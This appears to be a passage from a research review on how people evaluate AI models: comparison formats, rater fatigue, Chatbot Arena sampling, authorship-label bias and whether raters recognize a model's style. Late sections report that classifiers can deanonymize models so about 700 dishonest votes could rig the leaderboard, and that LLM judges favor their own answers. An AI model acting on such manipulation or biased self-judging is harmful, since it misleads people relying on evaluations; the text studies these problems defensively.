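The clearest gain is in consistency. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same mistake, translators who saw them separately usually marked it in only one, which created a false difference in quality. The rise in ties fits this explanation.

The new formats hardly changed the ranking. All three methods produced the same winner in all five Chinese–English pairs and in four of the five English–German ones. The choice-only format reversed the order in the remaining pair, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The formats did affect which differences were statistically significant. In one Chinese–English pair, the difference was not significant when translators marked errors (p = 0.28 alone, 0.23 side by side) but was when they simply chose the better translation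 (p < 0.001). In English–German, a human translation beat GPT-4 significantly when translators scored each alone, but the two were level when translators marked errors side by side.

Some of the gain in consistency may come from practice. The translators judged single outputs in 2023 and pairs in 2024, when they had more experience with the task. Their consistency also rose between systems they had never seen side by side, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened their standards generally, but an extra year of work could have had the same effect.

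Comparisons can also include more than two outputs. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score one to four English–Japanese translations per screen. With three per screen, the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average disagreement between two annotators fell from 20 points out of 100 to 17. A stronger neighbor lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. Choosing neighbors at random doesn't fully remove this contrast effect, because the best system never has a better neighbor and the worst always does. The effect slightly widens the score gaps between systems but doesn't change their ranking.

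In Zouhar and colleagues' ranking, the professional human translation came fifth out of ten, behind four machine systems, when annotators saw one translation at a time, but third when they saw three or four together. Each document had different annotators in the two formats, and the test had only 97 passages, so this change may be chance. If it isn't, the format of a study can affect whether a model appears to outperform a human professional.

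### Fatigue, practice and strain

The evidence that raters tire is weaker than most people would expect. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analyzed labels from 908 people who were each assigned 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive". They consider fatigue or boredom a plausible cause, but each tweet appeared at the same position for everyone who judged it, so they couldn't separate fatigue from learning or the influence of earlier tweets. Raters also labeled single items rather than comparing them, so the result doesn't show that tired raters would choose a different model.

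Broukhim and colleagues looked for the same decline in comparisons of chatbot responses and didn't find it. Each participant judged 20 pairs, and average ratings stayed level from the first pair to the last. Participants also worked faster as they went, and the researchers concluded that practice had made them more efficient. Listeners averaged 136 seconds per pair and readers 79, so a session took roughly 45 minutes for listeners and 25 for readers. The researchers consider sessions of up to an hour workable.

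The data don't fully support that conclusion. Every rater judged the same 20 pairs, so the study didn't compare short sessions with long ones. A steady average rating is also weak evidence that raters stayed careful, because a tired rater who gives every response the usual 70 doesn't change the average. The attention check came at the start, before anyone was tired, so it couldn't detect fatigue later in the session. Comparing rater agreement on early and late pairs, or repeating a few early pairs at the end, would be more informative. Until then, the safest precaution is to randomize the order for each rater, so that no model's responses are concentrated in the last half hour.

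Random order wouldn't help if working conditions changed what raters like throughout a project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise this possibility for the people whose choices companies use to train models. They suspect that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that comfort and validate. If a fraction f of the votes comes from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for such responses by δ, then

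observed preference = normal preference + f × δ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even contest becomes 53 to 47. Adding raters wouldn't correct this shift, and shared conditions would also make the result less precise than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and votes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes carry only as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

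All of these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a method for testing it, but report no measurements of raters. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material, and only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed to test it. For now, the framework gives good reason to record when each vote took place and what the rater had seen before it, but not to adjust any rankings.

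### Which models meet

Leaderboard operators also have to decide which models to compare. Uniform sampling gives every pair the same chance of being selected. All models then face a similar mix of opponents, so even their raw win rates are comparable, but many votes go to pairs in which one model is much stronger. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so a vote on the even match provides nearly three times as much information.

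Adaptive sampling directs votes to the pairs where the result is still uncertain, which gives a more precise ranking for the same number of votes. It also makes raw win rates misleading, because a model compared mostly with others of similar strength will win about half the time however good it is. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of opponents, but if the models don't lie on a single scale of strength, a model's score depends partly on which opponents it was compared with.

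Chiang and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling for Chatbot Arena, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site wasn't following that plan. On some days between January and March 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the comparisons the researchers sampled. The highest rate for any one model was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and suspected that they were appearing too rarely.

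A higher sampling rate makes a model's score more precise without raising it. Ten times as many votes cut the margin of error to about a third. The bias that Singh and colleagues describe came mainly from letting some companies test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 versions on the site in the period before Llama 4's release. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

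Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the higher score of two identical copies will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company that picks the top score benefits from both luck and a better model. More votes per version would reduce the part due to luck.

Heavy sampling can help a company indirectly by giving it more of the visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model that gains this way may actually please Arena's visitors more, but its lead is weaker evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

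Retiring models can distort the ranking too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although 47 were officially listed as retired. If prompts or tastes change after a model leaves, its old votes are no longer comparable with its rivals' new ones, and fewer active models have votes from both periods to link them.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit private testing, retire models evenhandedly and return to adaptive sampling. Publishing every score directly addresses the problem of a company picking its luckiest score. Adaptive sampling would make lucky scores rarer, but a company could still pick the luckiest one.

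## What happens when raters are told who wrote the output

In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students from a digital circuits course compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They knew which model had written each answer, and they chose which two models to compare. The researchers chose this design because students also pick AI tools by reputation outside a study. As a result, the votes reflect both the quality of the answers and the students' opinions of the brands.

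Removing the names helps less when raters have a stake in the result. They may be the study's own authors, or employees of the company that built one of the models. Some may have helped to produce the outputs, by writing the prompts or picking the best of several attempts, and they will recognize their own work without a label. (Raters with no such connection sometimes guess the author from the style, which is a separate problem.)

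### Isolating the effect of a name

Suppose raters who can see the models' names prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time. X may write better answers, or the raters may favor it because they already think well of it. Comparing this result with another laboratory's blind study won't show which explanation is right, because that study probably used different raters and prompts. To isolate the effect of knowing the source, researchers have to keep the texts the same and randomly assign what each rater is told about who wrote them.

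One version of this experiment shows the true names to a random half of the raters and nothing to the rest. It measures how much a study's result changes when the researchers reveal their sources. A stricter version also shuffles the names, so that the same text sometimes carries the wrong one:

effect of the label = share choosing a text labeled "human" − share choosing the same text labeled "AI"

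The false labels matter because a true label can draw attention to real flaws. A reader told that a machine wrote a poem may look for clichés and find them. If the same reader also finds clichés in a human poem labeled as machine-written, the label is causing the criticism.

### "Human" against "AI"

Haverals and Martin (2026) ran the stricter version of this test in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, first posted online in October 2025. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

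| Share of choices for GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The 13.7 points are the full effect of swapping the two labels. Revealing the sources in a real study only adds true labels, a change that lowered GPT-4's result by 7.5 points. GPT-4 had a small but statistically significant lead without labels, but the two authors were level with true labels.

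For human raters, the average of the true and swapped results is 54.7%, close to the blind figure of 55.3%. The label bias therefore canceled out when each text carried each label equally often, much as position bias does when each text appears equally often in each position on the screen. In principle, researchers who can't hide the sources could swap labels to correct for the bias, but they would have to deceive their raters.

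Queneau's fame may explain part of the shift among human raters. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so people were also choosing between a celebrated author and a chatbot. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar bias, but they used only language models as raters. Nobody knows how much the 13.7-point shift would shrink if people saw the plain labels.

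The labels may also have made raters less careful. Raters who saw no labels took 116 seconds to reach a verdict, while those who saw labels took about 90.

People seemed to resist the label when they could check the answer. One of the exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. When this passage carried its true label, 12 of 31 people chose it. When it carried Queneau's name, 6 of 33 did, the reverse of the usual shift. With so few people, and with this being one of 30 exercises, the difference could easily be chance. It fits the idea that labels matter most when a rater has no firmer basis for judging.

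In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect with everyday questions. They took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as why bugs fly into lights, and paired a human answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. Of 846 people, 401 saw accurate source labels and 445 saw none. People chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% with them.

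The paper's title overstates this result. People still chose the AI answers two-thirds of the time when they knew the source, so disclosure narrowed the AI's lead but did not reverse it. The evidence for even that change is modest. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors if every choice is treated as independent, but each person made four or five choices, so the true uncertainty is larger. The paper's regression doesn't correct for this because it allows for correlation between choices within each gender rather than within each person.

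A shift of 4 to 8 points matters most when scores are close. Claims that a model matches human professionals, like those that OpenAI's GDPval tests, involve close scores almost by definition, so a visible "AI" label could change the result.

### Why disclosure sometimes raises trust

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, appear to have found the opposite. They asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to rate abstracts of research papers. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one that Llama 3.1 8B had edited, and one that Llama had written from the full paper. Half the readers knew which version they were reading, while the rest had to guess. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

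| Version | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in the AI-written abstracts, but those scores rose by only 0.03. Their evidence is that the average score was significantly above zero among readers who were told who wrote the abstracts, but not among readers who guessed. That doesn't show that the two groups differed.

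The AI-written abstracts received the highest average trust of the three versions from readers who had to guess the author, and the lowest from readers who knew. Disclosure lowered trust in the AI-written abstracts by about 0.37 points relative to the human originals. In a head-to-head vote, that would look like the same preference for human work that the other experiments found. The sample is small, so the size of this shift is very uncertain.

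The general rise in trust probably has to do with the comparison group. Besides withholding authorship from those readers, Akpinar and colleagues asked them to judge whether an AI had been involved, and the readers' comments show that they searched both human and machine writing for suspicious phrases. Readers who were told the answer didn't need to search. Pairwise votes wouldn't show a rise in trust that all versions share.

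*Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge fallacies, offers some support for this reading. Average trust was 3.69 with a human label, 2.93 with an AI label and 2.83 with no label, and the last two are too close to tell apart. People seem to have raised their trust for a human author more than they lowered it for an AI one. A pairwise study can't distinguish a bonus for one side from a penalty for the other, but the ranking is the same either way.

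Labels don't always affect ratings. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), readers rated human and ChatGPT texts about equally for competence and trustworthiness, even when the page made it obvious which texts came from ChatGPT. Chatbots were still new to the public then, and people may have had fewer settled opinions about them.

### One model's name against another's

All of these experiments compare a human author with an AI, while most model comparisons are between two AIs. Randomized experiments that show people the same outputs under different model names are very hard to find. The students who compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini knew the names, but nobody swapped or hid them at random, so their votes can't show whether the names affected their choices.

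Existing results on human and AI labels are a poor guide to what would happen if raters were told which model wrote each output. A preference for human work may come from ideas about effort, sincerity or creativity, which don't favor one model over another. Raters associate brands with other things, such as a reputation for good code, a price, a disliked chief executive or months of daily use. A brand label could have a smaller effect than a human label, or a larger one among devoted users.

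Chatbot Arena could easily run the missing experiment by showing the models' true names before the vote in a random sample of its ordinary comparisons. The difference between those votes and the rest would measure the effect of the names. The site's existing votes on named models can't measure this effect because visitors choose those models themselves. Detecting a shift of 7.5 points in a close match-up would take about 700 votes with names and 700 without. Detecting a shift as small as the one Parshakov and colleagues found would take about 2,600 of each.

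Studies of how names affect LLM judges have had mixed results, and they can't replace an experiment on human raters. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts. Gemini picked its own posts as the best 11% of the time under their true label and 51% of the time when they carried Claude's name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models given a false identity favored the assigned name over their own in all cases but one. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that true names made newer models slightly less partial to their own answers. Eight judges, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ranked eight answers to 200 medical questions. A judge placed its own answer 1.24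 positions higher than the other judges did without names, and 1.15 positions higher with them. Hiding the names removed none of the self-preference, which presumably comes from judges favoring their own kind of answer. It is also unclear whether labels sway models more than people. Haverals and Martin found that they do, by a factor of 2.5, but according to the full title of *Label Over Logic?*, the reverse is true for judgments of fallacies.

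### The public test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company brought the old one back within about a day. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models blind. VentureBeat reported that visitors chose between two answers to the same prompt over 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. Among those who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5.

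With enough rounds, visitors could use the website to learn about their own taste. Someone with no preference will pick the same model in all five rounds of the shortest test about 6% of the time, so even that result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To meet it, a visitor needs to pick one model at least nine times in ten rounds, or fifteen times in twenty. Someone who had called GPT-5 useless but chose it in 16 of 20 rounds would have evidence that they like it more than they thought.

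The posted results are much weaker evidence about users in general. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results, and surprising or flattering results are more fun to post. If a slight majority of the posted results favor one model, a clear majority of all users could still prefer either one.

The developer also changed the outputs to hide which model wrote them. He instructed both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". GPT-5 answered without its reasoning mode. These choices improved the blinding but narrowed the comparison, since length, layout and reasoning are part of what people get when they use the product. Each round also consisted of a single answer, whereas many of the complaints came from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth over long conversations.

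A user who hated GPT-5 in daily use but preferred it in the website's blind test may have been reacting to its name in daily use, or may have disliked something the test left out. To tell which, the developer would have had to show the same short answers, with the names attached, to another random group of visitors.

### Raters with a stake in the result

Authors sometimes serve as raters because they are available and know the subject. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), outside experts made more than 1,200 evaluations of advice posted online and preferred answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to those from people. Three of the paper's co-authors then rated answers to 20 newer posts, to check that the result wasn't due to GPT-4o having seen the older ones in training, and they reached the same result. This is mildly reassuring about the training data but provides little evidence against bias, because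 the co-authors were testing their own paper's finding and had every reason to expect it to hold. The main result doesn't depend on their ratings, since it comes from the outside experts.

Employees are a harder case because they don't all have a stake in the model they rate. Sixteen of the 69 readers that Akpinar and colleagues recruited came from the researchers' institution, a large technology company. The study used Meta's Llama, which these readers had no obvious reason to favor. Staff who rate their own company's model against a rival's do have a reason to favor it, in addition to any shared taste, which blinding does not remove.

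A company could measure loyalty and taste separately by showing the same outputs to staff and outsiders, with names for a random half of each group. Suppose these are the win rates of the company's model:

| | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 50% | 52% |
| Staff | 58% | 67% |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff's blind preference for their company's model is 8 points higher than the outsiders'. That difference reflects taste. If seeing the names adds 9 points among staff and 2 among outsiders, about 7 points of the staff's increase come from working for the company. Companies that use their own staff as raters could measure the real figures in an afternoon.

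No such design works for people who wrote or selected the outputs, because they can't forget having done so, and they shouldn't rate that material.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have worried about the same problem for much longer. In a clinical trial, an assessor who knows which patients received the new drug may see more improvement in them. Some trials have used two assessors for the same patients, one who knew the treatment and one who didn't. This resembles a label experiment, with the patient in place of the text.

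The usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means that bad outcomes were less likely with the new treatment. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' shows how much knowing the treatment inflated its estimated benefit. If the blinded assessors' odds ratio is 0.80 and the ratio of odds ratios is 0.64, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio for the same patients is about 0.51.

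*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the figure of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. For subjective outcomes on a continuous scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. The two results agree well, since a standard conversion turns 0.23 standard deviations into a ratio of about 0.66.

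When Page and colleagues pooled studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as deaths or laboratory readings, the ratio was 1.01, or no effect. One likely reason is that assessors' expectations can't change an objective result such as a blood test. Another may be that the pooled studies compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials, which differ in many ways besides blinding.

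Later reviews suggest a smaller average effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies of trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors and estimated 0.86, with moderate certainty. They found 0.82 in comparisons between different trials. One study that adjusted for other weaknesses in the trials found 1.04, but they consider that estimate very uncertain.

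Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, analyzed 2,443 trials for the ROBES project. Trials with poor or unclear blinding of patients, staff or assessors had a ratio of 0.87. The average bias was no worse for subjective outcomes, but it varied far more from trial to trial. Savović and colleagues conclude that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable when the outcome is subjective. If the biases follow a normal distribution, their estimates imply that about one unblinded trial in four would understate the treatment's benefit instead of exaggerating it.

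### Do the clinical figures apply to AI models?

It is tempting to take the 0.64 and apply it to an unblinded comparison of two chatbots. Between equal models, it would give the favored one 61% of the votes, or a lead of nearly 80 points on the chess-style scale. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. Knowing the source of an output changes how people judge it.
2. Judging an output resembles judging a subjective medical outcome.
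3. Raters mostly lean in the same direction, as clinical assessors usually lean towards the new treatment.
4. Their lean is about as strong as the assessors'.

The experiments with "human" and "AI" labels support the claim that knowing the source changes judgments. It is still an assumption, though a reasonable one, that telling raters which of two models wrote an output has the same effect.

Ratings of tone, style and helpfulness are comparable to subjective clinical outcomes, but judgments of whether a program runs or crashes are much less so. Most votes on chatbots are closer to the subjective end. The clinical evidence for treating subjective and objective outcomes differently is less clear than it looks. In the ROBES data, poor blinding was associated with the same average exaggeration for deaths as for subjective outcomes, a ratio of 0.83 in both. An assessor's hopes can't change whether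 a patient has died, so something else must explain part of that figure, perhaps better care for patients on the new drug or generally weaker trials. Neither has an equivalent when people compare two finished texts.

The weakest premise is that raters all lean the same way. Doctors who test a new drug usually hope that it works, but users of GPT-4o and GPT-5 hoped for different things, and opposite loyalties largely cancel out. Suppose blind raters would prefer model X to model Y 70% of the time. If names then sway half the raters towards X and half towards Y, each as strongly as in the clinical figure, X's win rate becomes 69%. If the models are equally good, and names sway four-fifths of raters towards one and the rest towards the other, the favored model wins about 57% of the time. Its win rate would come near the full 61% only in a group with a common loyalty, such as one company's staff.

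Clinical assessors don't always favor the new treatment. Page and colleagues report a set of trials that compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form. The ratio in these trials was 1.33, so unblinded assessors leaned towards the old form, although the interval (0.98 to 1.82) just includes no effect. The assessors may have expected a drip to work better than a pill. Raters who expect an older or more famous model to win could similarly lean towards that model.

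To compare how strongly raters favored one side, the next table converts each result into the share of votes that side would get in an otherwise even contest. The ranges for the two label experiments are somewhat too narrow because they treat every choice as independent.

| Source | What raters or assessors knew | Favored side's share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Human or AI author, literary passages | 57% | 53–62% |
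| Parshakov and colleagues | Human or AI author, everyday questions | 54% | 51–58% |
| Page and colleagues | Treatment, subjective yes-or-no outcomes | 61% | 51–70% |
| Pitre and colleagues | Treatment, yes-or-no outcomes | 54% | 52–55% |
| Savović and colleagues | Treatment, blinding of any kind | 53% | 52–56% |

The label experiments and the clinical reviews give similar estimates, mostly between 53% and 57%. The much-quoted 0.64 is the highest and least precise of the five. Label effects of this size would rarely reverse a lopsided result. A model that wins 70% of blind comparisons would still win about 63% even if the strongest label effect in the table's first two rows worked against it. But visible names could change the order at the top of a leaderboard, because 54% corresponds to about 28 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between the top two models in LMArena's sample ranking.

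Researchers can't use these figures to correct an unblinded result, because the bias varies in direction and size from study to study. Subtracting four points from the more famous model's score, for example, may make the result less accurate. Instead, they can show a random sample of the same outputs, without names, to new raters from the same pool. The difference between the two sets of votes estimates the bias in their study.

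## When raters recognize a model from its style

Hiding the models' names keeps raters blind only if they can't work out which model is which. Sometimes a model reveals its own name, as Grok occasionally did in GDPval. Stock phrases, punctuation and layout can also point to a model, as can speed when one answer finishes long before the other. Copilot Arena hid differences in speed by waiting for both models to finish before showing either code suggestion.

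Style recognition is a rater's inference, correct or mistaken, about who produced an output. It differs from style preference, which means liking a feature for itself. Suppose a rater votes for an answer written in one-line paragraphs. Blinding has failed if the rater took the paragraphs as a sign of ChatGPT and voted for ChatGPT, but it has worked if the rater simply found them easy to read, however poor a reason that may be. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the vote alone.

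### Habits that give a model away

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked five language models to name the source of stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies, and to list the features behind each answer. They pooled these lists into a profile of each company's style. OpenAI's models hedge their claims, favor aphorisms and drop the comma before "and" in a list. Anthropic's put spaces around their dashes, treat opposing views charitably and end quietly. Google's use many adjectives and clichés, and mix curly with straight quotation marks. These are only tendencies, since a habit could enter a profile if it appeared in a quarter of the company's texts in one genre.

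Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

A rater who can recognize a company's style, but not the specific version, could favor the brand but not one version of it. Recognition is therefore a bigger threat when a study compares two companies' models than when a company tests its new model against its old one. Famous versions may be an exception. In the public blind test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o, the developer removed formatting because he found the two models too easy to tell apart.

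Raters can also misidentify a model. Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues point out that this fits Anthropic's reports that both companies had trained models on Claude's outputs. A human rater who made the same mistake would credit or blame Kimi for Claude's reputation, which would distort the ranking as much as voting on a correct guess.

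### What people can recognize

Language models made all of these guesses, and they have processed far more AI-generated text than any rater has read. Most of the evidence on people concerns the easier task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine freelancers to read 60 English nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half for the same headlines. The four who didn't use AI for writing were close to guessing: they flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones.

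Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all. Some came from other models, and some from a model instructed to avoid the usual giveaways. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five noticed.

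The majority vote overstates how well the individuals did. One of the five caught only 59% of the AI articles and missed every one in the last batch, which was meant to sound human. Five people are also too few to show how common the skill is.

A much larger experiment found no such skill in the average person. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments and could not reliably distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people. This is compatible with Russell's result because each participant made only about two judgments, so the experiment measured average performance and could easily have missed a skilled minority. If one participant in twenty were as good as Russell's five and the rest were guessing, participants overall would label AI texts as AI-written only about 4 percentage points more often than they would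 human texts.

How well blinding works therefore depends partly on the rater pool. Heavy users of AI are the hardest raters to blind, but researchers may recruit them because they know what they want from AI. There are probably more heavy users now than when Russell and colleagues did their study, though the models' writing styles have changed too.

Tests of whether people can name the specific model are hard to find, but the freelancers' results offer a hint. One of the five, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, caught 97% of the GPT-4o articles but only 80% of Claude's. In the Claude batch, this freelancer also wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles, up from none. But three others who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, so most of what they had learned applied to AI writing in general.

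The ability to recognize AI output matters when a model is compared with a human professional, because a rater who spots the AI knows which output is which. When two models are compared, a rater who wants to favor one has to tell one company's style from another's. So the evidence that raters can break blinding is fairly strong for comparisons between AI and humans, but weak for leaderboards.

### Anonymity on Chatbot Arena

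Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. It also filtered out votes in which a response mentioned a model's name, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The filter matters because chatbots usually name themselves or their maker when asked, but neither measure hides a model's style.

The site also gives visitors an unusually good chance to learn the models' styles. It names both models after each vote, so someone who votes 50 times sees 100 answers matched with the models that wrote them. Russell's freelancers had no such feedback. It is an open question whether regular visitors learn from the site's feedback, and most people probably vote too rarely to learn much.

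Arena could use its own voting records to check whether visitors learn to recognize and favor a brand. If they do, they should vote for it more often as they gain experience, compared with newcomers voting on the same pair of models. A rise wouldn't prove this, since visitors' tastes could also change, but the absence of a rise would be evidence against it. Arena could also slow the learning by revealing the models' names only after several votes, as the GPT-5 test did, though visitors might then enjoy the site less and vote less often.

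Scores from before and after a model's release offer another comparison. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, each unreleased model has its own label instead of a name, and its score is treated as preliminary after release until enough new votes arrive. Before release, visitors can't recognize the model from using it elsewhere, though they may recognize the style of its maker's other models. If scores tended to change after release, recognition could be one reason, but so could new opponents or different prompts.

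Software can identify models far more reliably than people have been shown to. In the 2025 study, researchers from Google and four universities trained simple classifiers to distinguish one model's answers from those of 21 others. Classifiers that used only how often each word appeared were more than 95% accurate for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Those that used only the number of words in an answer were 67% to 78% accurate on English prompts.

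These figures are weak evidence of how well human voters can recognize a model. The researchers trained each classifier on about 40 of the model's answers to a single prompt and tested it on more answers to that same prompt, and no voter prepares that way. The test was also easier than picking a model out of a real mix, because half the answers came from the target. If all 22 models appeared equally often and a classifier erred 5% of the time, just over half of the answers it attributed to the target would come from other models.

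The classifiers do show that a determined group could break the site's anonymity. In simulations on past votes, about 700 dishonest votes moved the second-placed model to first, although it already had 20,000 votes, and about 3,100 moved the fifth-placed model to first. The site's operators said they knew of no real attempt. They already had bot protection and rate limits, and they were adding logins.

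Honest fans could have a similar effect without planning anything. Suppose two models are equally good, and 5% of votes come from people who recognize one of them and always choose it. Its win rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 50% = 52.5%

This equals about 17 points on the chess-style scale, less than the 26-point gap between the top two models in LMArena's sample ranking. If the other model has as many fans, the two groups cancel out. Recognition would therefore change the order only of models with close scores, and only if one model had many more fans or detractors who could recognize it.

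### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters who they think produced each output. The biostatistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed a simple index for this in 2004, for use in clinical trials:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

If 60 raters guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 20 say they don't know, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. The index ranges from −1, when everyone is wrong, to 1, when everyone is right. A value of 0 means that right and wrong guesses are equally common, as they would be if raters tossed coins. A value of 0.4 could mean that 40 raters recognized the model and the other 60 were guessing or unsure. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.24 to 0.56.

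Researchers need to calculate the index separately for each kind of output, because a rater who calls everything AI-written scores 1 on the AI outputs and −1 on the human ones without being able to tell them apart. On the first batch of articles in Russell and colleagues' study, the freelancers who didn't write with AI scored 0.13 on the AI articles and −0.03 on the human ones. The frequent users scored 0.85 and 0.92.

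The score also assumes only two possible authors. A rater who guesses at random among five companies will be right 20% of the time and score −0.6, even if blinding is perfect. To test recognition of a particular model, researchers can name the two models and ask raters which one wrote each answer.

A high index doesn't prove that raters recognized anyone's style, because they may have guessed correctly just because one output was better. Suppose experts prefer the human professional's file to the model's in 70 of 100 pairs, purely on quality. If the researchers then ask which file came from the human, and every expert names the one they preferred, 70 guesses will be right and 30 wrong. The index is again 0.4, although authorship didn't influence any vote. Clinical trials have the same problem, since patients who get better tend to guess that they took the real drug.

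The standard solution is to collect raters' guesses about the source before they judge quality, or to collect them on separate items. Asking first makes raters look for signs of AI, as it did with Akpinar and colleagues' readers. Asking about separate items at the end of the session avoids this.

Even when raters guess authorship on separate items, they can use quality as a clue, for instance by assuming that the clumsier text is the machine's. The guesses are more informative when researchers use them to divide raters into those who can recognize the author and those who can't, then compare how the two groups voted in the main study. If their votes match, recognition probably made little difference. If their votes differ, the cause could still be taste, since people who recognize AI writing tend to use AI more.

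In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rate answers to mental health questions, some from therapists and some from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The recruitment notice did not mention AI. After finishing all the ratings, participants saw the same answers again and said how likely each was to come from an AI. This order kept the guessing task from influencing the ratings, but the guesses could have reflected judgments of quality, because participants had already decided which answers they liked.

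Participants correctly identified the source of both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, and about 10% were unsure. Wang and colleagues consider this well above chance, which they put at 16%, the rate expected if people chose at random from the five points of the answer scale. Someone who assumed that each pair had one human and one AI answer and tossed a coin would be right half the time, and by that standard the participants did little better than chance.

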